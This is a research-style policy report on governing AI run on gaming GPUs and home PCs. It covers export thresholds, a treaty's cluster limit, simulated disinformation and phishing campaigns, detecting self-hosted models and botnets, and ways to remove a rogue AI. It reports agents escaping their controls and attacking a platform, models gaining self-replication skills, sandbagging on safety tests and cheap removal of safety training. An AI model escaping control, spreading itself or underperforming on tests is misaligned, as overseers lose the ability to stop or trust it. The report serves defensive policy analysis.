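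IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. However, IAPS expected data-center GPUs to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. The stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the frontier. It would probably provide a fifth or less of the computing power of China's own AI chips.

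This analysis is about a buyer who gathers gaming cards into a large cluster, which would make the cards detectable again. It doesn't estimate what they could do if they stayed in people's homes.

IAPS nevertheless advised the US government to keep the distinction between data-center and consumer chips for the time being. Chip designers can get around the obvious alternative, a purely technical limit, by building products that fall just under it, and IAPS knew of no proposed definition that would prevent this. It also wanted officials to watch where gaming cards went, refuse exemptions for blacklisted buyers and for future cards highly suitable for AI, and replace the distinction once a better definition existed.

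According to SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China*, Nvidia made a Chinese version of the RTX 5090 with the same memory and number of general-purpose cores, but cut its AI speed from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's advertised speeds are for 4-bit numbers and are doubled by a shortcut that TPP doesn't count. The original card therefore has a TPP of 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704, and the Chinese version has 4,750, just under the US limit of 4,800.

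The United States then tightened its restrictions, and Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping that version too. Its successor, the RTX 5090D V2, had less memory and lower bandwidth. AI developers in China still bought it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*, but Chinese customs reportedly banned the card in May 2026. The outlet suggests that Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese chips.

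The distinction that IAPS defended appears in License Exception NAC, an exemption run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The 2024 text of BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* excludes the most powerful chips if their maker designed or marketed them for data centers. A gaming card of the same power can qualify, but the exporter must first notify BIS and include documents showing how the maker markets it. BIS guidance allows only one end user per notification and no distributors. This procedure might suit a sale to one company, but it doesn't work for selling cards to gamers through shops.

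The newest US rule, which BIS released on 16 November, moves further towards regulating data centers. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that exporters need a license if they know that advanced GPUs are going to overseas data centers that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit, equal to about 760 H100s or 1,790 RTX 5090s, applies to the combined computing of linked data centers. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the rule also requires licenses to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. None of these requirements limits what someone in the United States or Europe may buy or run at home.

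Even data-center chips get past the controls on them. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia AI chips were still reaching China through universities and shipments via Southeast Asia. Gaming cards would be much harder to track, since shops sell tens of millions of them a year.

### A treaty limit of 16 H100s

A much stricter proposal, a draft treaty, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The treaty would require countries to move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. The obligation applies to any "covered chip cluster", which the treaty's *Article II* defines as AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,840 trillion 16-bit operations per second (a total processing performance, or TPP,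 of 253,440).

Chips count as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, have links between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second, or are "networked to perform workloads together". The definition of AI chips includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, so gaming cards count.

By TPP, it takes 38 RTX 5090s to exceed the limit (253,440 ÷ 6,704 = 37.8). At launch prices these cards cost $76,000, compared with about $500,000 for 16 H100s. But gaming cards run at half speed when they add up 16-bit results with the higher precision that training normally needs. At that precision, an RTX 5090 does about 210 trillion operations per second, and it takes 76 cards to exceed the limit. The treaty's definition gives both units and treats them as equivalent, which is true for an H100 but not for a gaming card.

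The table applies the limit to arrangements from earlier sections, using TPP.

| Arrangement | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 PCs with RTX 5090s sharing Mistral Large 4 | 7.2 | No |
| 44 PCs with RTX 5090s sharing Kimi K3 | 18.6 | Yes |
| 4 Mac Studios sharing Kimi K2 | under 1 | No |
| 1 million PCs with 8 GB cards, each serving only its owner | 0.06 each | No |
| 1 million such PCs working for one operator | about 60,000 in total | Probably |

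The condition about performing workloads together is the one that matters for a swarm. Any joint workload counts, so slow connections don't exempt it. If bandwidth were the only test, about 250 homes with 100 Mbps connections could join before their combined bandwidth reached 25 Gbps.

But a swarm can run a very large model while staying under the size limit. The 17 PCs in the table would fall below even a limit of 8, the figure in the book, which the drafters say might become necessary. The treaty's limit is based on arithmetic capacity and ignores memory, so four Mac Studios count for very little towards it.

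The wording is less clear for independent small models. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" could include every gaming card in a city. But the drafters' notes on If Anyone Builds It describe clusters as interconnected chips, so people who run models only for themselves would fall outside the definition. AI Horde is a borderline case, because its volunteers' machines share a queue of work but not a model. Agents on different PCs that divide one task and exchange text seem to fit the definition more clearly.

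The drafters set the threshold at 16 H100s mainly with training in mind. They calculate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the treaty's ban on training begins. They also wanted to exempt hobbyists, very few of whom own that many chips. Countries would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, which would include an order for three RTX 5090s but not two.

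A lower limit would also be hard to enforce. The drafters think authorities could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Exempting small machines makes sense if the main danger is a new, more capable model, since a few gaming cards are too slow to train one, but it makes less sense if the models people already have are a serious danger.

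### The proliferation critique

Kembery calls the usual approach to controlling AI the "Big Compute" paradigm. It assumes that dangerous AI comes from a few visible companies with huge data centers, and that the amount of computing used in training indicates how dangerous a model is. He argues that five developments are undermining these assumptions: models are getting smaller, developers can hide them or leave them unreported, users can add capabilities after training, computing can be decentralized, and companies publish weights.

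He argues convincingly that changes after training matter. He cites an estimate that techniques such as better prompting can improve a model as much as increasing its training computation 5 to 20 times would, for less than 1% of the cost. A threshold based on training computation doesn't count these improvements. He also cites research estimating that language models become twice as efficient about every 8.4 months, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months. Extending a separate cost projection, he calculates that training a model like Microsoft's Phi-3 could cost $83 in 2029.

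The $83 figure is speculative, and anyone who can download a better model has no reason to train an old one again. Decentralized computing was also tiny when Kembery wrote. He compares Akash, a marketplace that offered 85 A100 data-center GPUs, with a mid-sized AI company that might own 5,400. Judging by the peer-to-peer networks of 2026, this doesn't seem to have changed much for running large models. The part of his argument about small open-weight models has held up best.

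Sastry and colleagues expect controls on any fixed level of AI capability to weaken as costs fall, though the most capable models at any given time will still need enormous clusters.

### Simulated campaigns on ten old chips

The most detailed attempt to show that small models already matter is *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), by a researcher at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Puri defines low-compute models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters and asks how much hardware someone would need to do serious harm with them.

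Puri first averaged the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date and score, Puri took the models that beat the score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. This is close to the elevenfold yearly fall implied by the densing law, but Puri acknowledges that tuning models to the tests may exaggerate this drop too.

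The second part of the study recreates four kinds of attack at the scale of real cases:

| Campaign | Real case | Simulated output |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum | 50,000–100,000 posts in 15–30 days |
| Targeted phishing | A 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million | 2,500–25,000 emails in 15–30 days |
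| Fake nude images for blackmail | DeepNude, an app from 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images in 50–100 days |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone scams reported in 2023 | Spoken replies within 1–2 seconds |

Puri measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic various text, image and speech models needed on an Nvidia V100, a data-center chip from 2017. Puri then varied model size, message length and the other settings in a simulation. To cover steps the simulation left out, such as researching the victims, Puri raised the upper estimates tenfold. Ten V100s could still meet every campaign's highest requirements, and Puri says someone could buy them second-hand for thousands of dollars.

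The result is similar for the text campaigns on a gaming PC. The largest disinformation campaign would require 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. At 40 tokens per second, one PC with an 8 GB graphics card running K2 Horizon 7B could generate them in about three days.

Puri cautions that it is "not totally proven" that models of this size perform well enough to carry out the campaigns. Some studies Puri cites suggest that they might. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones, and in another, people recognised fake faces only about 60% of the time. But the simulation measures output, and a campaign that matches the number of Brexit tweets might not match their effect, which is itself uncertain. The phishing simulation also assumes that the attacker has already broken into company email accounts.

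### Would a lower threshold help?

If current limits let these campaigns through, governments could try lowering them. Puri argues that this would disrupt ordinary work, because five legitimate uses of AI all needed more computing than the simulated campaigns. The figures in the study support this only in part. They are in trillions of operations:

| Legitimate use | Total computing |
|---|---|
| Training a recommendation system | 1,000,000–10,000,000 |
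| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1,000,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10,000–100,000 |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for phishing for a day | 100–1,000 |
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call center | 10–100 |

A disinformation campaign in the middle of Puri's range would have 75,000 posts of 75 tokens each. Writing them with a 7-billion-parameter model, which needs about 14 billion operations per token, would take about 79,000 trillion operations. That is far more than the totals for screening email and transcribing calls, and within the range for driving. The email total looks too low, because 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each would make 10 million tokens, while the study counts 800,000. Correcting this would raise the email total to about 10,000 trillion operations, still less than the campaign needs.

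Puri's broader conclusion still holds despite these problems. An RTX 4060, a common gaming card, can do about 15 trillion operations per second, so an hour and a half of a demanding game could take as many operations as writing all those posts. Any limit on the quantity of computing that was strict enough to stop the campaign would also restrict gaming.

### What control of large clusters still achieves

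Defenders of compute governance can reply that small models are first trained on large clusters. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed the treaty's drafters assume, this would take almost 12 years on 16 H100s and about ten weeks on 1,000. Many small models are also trained on the outputs of larger ones. A government that controlled every large cluster could therefore slow or stop the development of better small models, though it couldn't remove those already in circulation.

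A second reply is that somebody has to release the weights before they can spread. Intervening in the developer's decision is much better than intervening on millions of PCs, because developers are few and easy to identify. But the intervention has to come early. According to Puri, people downloaded DeepNude more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies appeared on other sites after the original page closed. Each country also controls only its own developers. Alibaba, a Chinese company, makes several of the best models for gaming cards, so American or European rules on release would not be enough.

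Defenders also have far more computing power than most attackers. Sastry and colleagues propose using data centers to prepare for what ungovernable hardware will later be able to do, for example by subsidizing computing for people who build cyberdefenses. A defender with early access to a frontier model could use the frontier's 5-to-12-month lead to find and fix software flaws.

This is a good answer for software if people install the fixes, but a weaker one for biology. Puri points out that designing a pathogen with AI may be much easier than producing a vaccine and getting it to a whole population. Many companies also lack the money or staff to use defensive tools, however much computing power exists elsewhere.

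### Measures for small models

Puri discusses the first four measures in the table. Sastry and colleagues discuss the last two for data-center chips and advise against including consumer hardware. The table includes those two because they are the obvious ways to extend hardware controls to homes. The costs to users are mostly judgments, since nobody has priced these measures.

| Measure | Cost to ordinary users | Main weakness |
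|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous skills before release | Fewer free models, or later ones | Developers can make a model do badly on purpose |
| Building filters and watermarks into models | Refusals of some harmless requests | People who have the weights can remove them |
| Using AI to detect scams and fix software | False alarms, and possibly scanning of private messages | Little help against biological attacks |
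| Making society more resilient | Some public spending, and checks on a few purchases | Slow, and many organisations must cooperate |
| Chips that stop working without a renewed license | Loss of privacy, and a risk that hackers disable the device | Existing devices don't have the feature |
| A register of gaming cards | Identity checks for buyers | About 250 million gaming GPUs are already in use |

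Built-in filters place little burden on users but offer little protection in open-weight models. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. The altered model then answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

Licensed chips and a register would place the heaviest burden on people who have done nothing wrong, and would take years to have much effect because old cards keep working. They would also require governments to monitor home computers, which Sastry and colleagues specifically wanted to avoid.

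Testing before release looks more promising, because it puts the burden on a few developers instead of everyone with a PC. It needs a regulator with enough technical skill to keep the tests up to date, and it works only for developers within that regulator's reach.

Some resilience measures work without finding the model. Someone who gets the design of a virus from an AI still needs a laboratory and materials to make it. A supplier that checks its customers can refuse an order for those materials whether the AI ran in a data center or on a laptop, and most PC owners wouldn't notice the check.

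## Would many small models on consumer devices go unnoticed?

One small model on a home computer could easily go unnoticed by everyone but the owner, because it needs no network connection to generate text. Many models working for one operator would probably be noticed, because they have to send messages or visit websites, and other people can see the results. They would be much harder to remove than to notice. Police and security companies have broken up large networks of hijacked computers, but some came back, and one still infected nearly a million machines six years later.

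### Models that anyone can count

The largest public survey of self-hosted models comes from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes 293 days of scanning for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. The scans found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't require a password. Anyone who queries an open host can see which models it has and whether they can use tools.

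Only a minority of the hosts were stable. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for 76% of all observations. Another 36% of hosts appeared only once.

Most hosts ran small models, with Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 the most common families. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compressed formats recorded in the scans used 4 bits. At 4 bits, a model of that size takes up roughly 5 to 9 GB, so it would fit on many gaming cards and laptops. SentinelLABS reads this as a sign of ordinary hardware, but the scans couldn't identify the hardware, and the same 4-bit format was also the most popular on the big cloud platforms.

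It is also unclear how many of the hosts were in people's homes. By one classification, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. By another, telecom and residential networks had 32% of the hosts, the same share as the largest cloud companies.

A second survey, *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found fewer signs of Ollama running in homes. It scanned the public internet for Ollama every day for a year from February 2025. Of the 43% of addresses with registered names, 57% belonged to cloud and hosting companies and 22% to internet providers. Many more homes could be among the addresses without registered names. Residential addresses also tended to disappear sooner, perhaps because people turn off their computers or because providers give them new addresses.

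The 175,108 hosts are a total for the whole period, and far fewer are open at once. Xu and colleagues found an average of 13,254 a day, and half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. In February 2026, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269. Xu and colleagues' counts are somewhat low because they checked only Ollama's standard port, the numbered network channel it uses by default. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found over 25% of hosts on other ports. If that share also applied to the year-long survey, the true average would be about 18,000.

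Many of these hosts can't do much. The model Xu and colleagues saw most often was the 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, a file of only 271 MB. By January 2026, about 6,400 hosts a day listed it.

The surveys found self-hosted models on thousands of networks, and researchers can count those that respond to requests from anyone on the internet. The surveys can't show how many people run models privately, because home routers and firewalls normally block the incoming requests that these scans rely on. Even 18,000 hosts would be less than 0.004% of the roughly 500 million gaming GPUs and suitable laptops estimated earlier.

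### Traces on the network

In a guest article for VentureBeat, the engineer Jayachander Reddy Kandakatla warns companies that their network monitoring may show no sign of an employee's local model.

The model still has to communicate to affect anyone else. K2 Horizon 7B on a gaming PC could write a 200-token message every five seconds, or about 17,000 a day. Each message would be only around 1 KB, but an email provider or social network would find it very odd for one household to send so many. A million PCs working for one operator would also need a way to receive their tasks.

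A swarm leaves traces even when it is only running the model. When 17 gaming PCs share a trillion-parameter model, each sends about 25 KB per second for one conversation, which wouldn't stand out because a video stream uses far more. But the machines must stay in contact while the model runs, and each one stores the addresses of some of the others. An investigator who joined a Petals swarm could look up its members in the shared directory.

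The table compares the two arrangements, using figures from earlier sections.

| Trace | Small model on one gaming PC | Trillion-parameter model on 17 gaming PCs |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic while generating | None | About 25 KB per second from each PC |
| Traffic when acting | Messages, logins, web requests | The same, from at least one machine |
| Others who can tell it is running | Possibly nobody | The other participants |
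| Graphics memory in use | About 4.5 GB | About 31 GB per PC |
| Load on the GPU | Heavy while generating | Under 1% of the time, for one conversation |

### Traces on the device

Electricity use reveals a data center much more readily than a model running at home. A gaming PC that runs a model for six hours a day at 200 watts uses 36 kWh a month, about 4% of what an average American household uses. The power company couldn't tell this from someone playing games. A PC with an RTX 5090 running a model around the clock would use about 17 kWh a day, more than half of the average household's total, and whoever pays the bill would probably notice.

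Users would notice a model sooner on a battery-powered device. At the rates Tummalapalli and colleagues measured, it would drain an iPhone in under four hours and a gaming laptop in under one.

The model also competes with the owner's other programs for memory. K2 Horizon 7B takes up more than half the memory of an 8 GB graphics card, so a demanding game might stutter or fail to start. LFM3-1.7B needs about an eighth of the memory of an 8 GB phone, which could make other apps close more often. An owner might notice these problems without guessing the cause.

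Security software can look for more specific evidence. Kandakatla recommends checking company laptops for model files larger than 2 GB, programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp, and repeated heavy GPU use by unapproved software. He gives no figures on how often these checks succeed. They suit companies better than households, because running a model on a home PC is legitimate and antivirus software wouldn't normally block it.

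### Owners who agree, owners who don't look, and victims

These signs lead to a complaint only if the owner objects. People who join AI Horde or Darkbloom expect their computer's fans to run and have no reason to report it. Such networks also advertise for new members and publish figures about their activity, so they aren't hidden.

Owners of open Ollama hosts often seem to give them little attention. Xu and colleagues tracked five security flaws and found that 0.4% to 2.9% of addresses with an outdated version were running the fixed one by the end of the study. The year's most common version dated from 2024.

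Other people notice these hosts. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) describes logs from a honeypot, a decoy computer that records what strangers try to do to it. Many requests contained the question in the title, and Stevens interprets them as a search for models to use for free. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use open hosts to write spam and phishing emails while the owner pays for the electricity.

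People whose devices are hijacked have the strongest reason to object, but they may not know it has happened. The best evidence about how long hijacking can go undetected comes from botnets, networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely.

### What happened to large botnets

The sizes in this table come from police forces and security researchers, who count differently, so they are only roughly comparable. For example, several computers may share one IP address, and one computer may use several addresses over time.

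| Botnet | Reported size | What exposed it | Time until the main action against it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2008) | About 9 million PCs in early 2009 | Rapid spread through a flaw in Windows | 3 months | Nearly a million machines still infected after six years |
| Mirai (2016) | About 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices | Scanning for victims, then floods of traffic that took websites offline | 16 months, until its creators pleaded guilty | Other criminals reused its code |
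| Retadup (2017) | 850,000 PCs | Researchers who studied its malware | About 2 years | French police used its own server to delete it |
| Emotet (2014) | 1.6 million computers in under 10 months | Emails with infected attachments | More than 6 years | It returned 10 months later |
| 911 S5 (2014) | 19 million IP addresses | Fraud committed through victims' connections | 10 years | Police arrested its alleged operator, who had already closed it and reopened it under another name |

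Most of these botnets came to light because of what they did to other people, not because owners noticed a slow computer. This supports the idea that a network of models would be most visible when it acts. But visibility doesn't guarantee quick removal. Security companies had known about Emotet for years before police from eight countries seized its servers in January 2021.

The Retadup malware is the closest match to running AI on hijacked computers, because it used victims' processors to mine cryptocurrency. Mining keeps a processor working hard continuously, yet the malware reached hundreds of thousands of PCs. It also had the best outcome, because a design flaw in its control server let the security company Avast and the French police order the infected machines to delete the malware.

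A group of companies and researchers took over the web addresses that the Conficker malware contacted for instructions, and the criminals eventually abandoned it. The infected PCs remained infected, and researchers at Delft University of Technology reported in 2015 that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

The device owners in the 911 S5 case are hard to class as either careless or victims, because many had installed the software themselves as part of a free app that promised a private internet connection. A language model could reach devices the same way, inside an app that people install for another purpose.

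These botnets are an imperfect precedent. A botnet of language models would be harder to build than most of them, because the cameras in Mirai couldn't run a language model and a 4.5 GB file is thousands of times larger than typical malware. There would also be more for owners to notice. But ordinary bots do little without instructions from a server, so seizing the server makes most of them harmless. Seizing a server would achieve less if the models could plan their own work and spread by themselves.

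Today's models don't appear to be able to do this outside the laboratory. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that frontier models were improving at several skills needed to copy themselves across the internet, but only in simplified test environments. AISI cautioned that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

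### From finding a model to removing it

A daily scan can find an open model within a day, but working out who is responsible for it is harder. An IP address points to a network, and only the internet provider may know which customer was using the address. SentinelLABS couldn't determine the type of network for 16 to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. If the host belongs to a victim, finding its owner still doesn't identify the attacker.

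Governments would need to know who or what was behind an attack before deciding how to respond. In a RAND exercise, participants acted as senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that properly attributing the attack became a key need because the international response depended on it.

How easily a model can be removed depends on where it is running. Xu and colleagues calculate that ten cloud and hosting providers account for 47% of the open hosts they observed, weighted by how long each host stayed online. Those providers could warn their customers or disconnect the machines. SentinelLABS points out that when a model runs in a home, security teams often have no contract or legal authority to act. Warning owners one by one would also have limited effect, because about 770 addresses leave the population each day and a similar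 number join, a daily turnover of almost 6%.

AI companies can act much faster against models on their own servers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents escaped their controls and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI now wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. No such system protects against an open-weight model running on someone's gaming PC, because the model's developer can't see what that copy is doing or stop it.

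### Can anyone remove them all?

SentinelLABS argues that Ollama hosts cannot be turned off through centralized action because they are spread across thousands of networks and many countries. Axios similarly says that powerful AI systems running on many computers have "no single plug to pull".

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers how far a government could go to stop a highly capable AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. This is a much more serious threat than a network of small models. One option is to shut down the internet. The most practical way might be to disable the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of their twelve operators have headquarters in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups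 would still work for about a day.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be even harder. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but many private and satellite links would survive. The shutdown would also do enormous harm to people. Vermeer concludes that these methods could at best contain the AI, and that people would then have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work.

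An internet shutdown would stop a model split across homes at the next token, because its parts could no longer exchange data. Independent small models would keep running on their own devices, but they couldn't contact anyone.

Vermeer also examines detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Nobody knows how many computers would fail, because buildings provide some shielding. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack. A third option, releasing specialised AI programs to hunt down the rogue AI or use up its computing power, is speculative and could create a new problem of the same kind. The paper's main conclusion is that governments have no reliable technical way to remove an AI that has spread worldwide.

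### Would the leftovers matter?

The opposing view is that complete removal may not be necessary. Sastry and colleagues expect the most capable models to keep needing enormous clusters, so defenders could use better AI than anyone relying on scattered home computers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society should focus on withstanding misuse, because trying to stop AI from spreading is unlikely to work. Their arguments suggest that a small number of weak leftover models would be tolerable, though none of them claims such models would be harmless.

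If an operator controlled a million gaming PCs and the authorities cleaned up 99% of them, 10,000 would remain. By a rough calculation, about 1,600 of those would be available at any moment, and together they would write 64,000 tokens per second, enough to produce all 100,000 posts in Puri's largest simulated disinformation campaign in under three minutes. Even a very successful clean-up might therefore leave the operator with more capacity than it could use for mass messaging. The remaining copies would be much less dangerous at work that requires skill, such as a long project or an attack on a well-defended company.

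The argument for tolerating leftover copies is weakest where one good answer is enough to cause serious harm. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon needs only one copy of a capable model, which can run on one computer with little or no network traffic, so removing the other 999,999 copies wouldn't affect that person.
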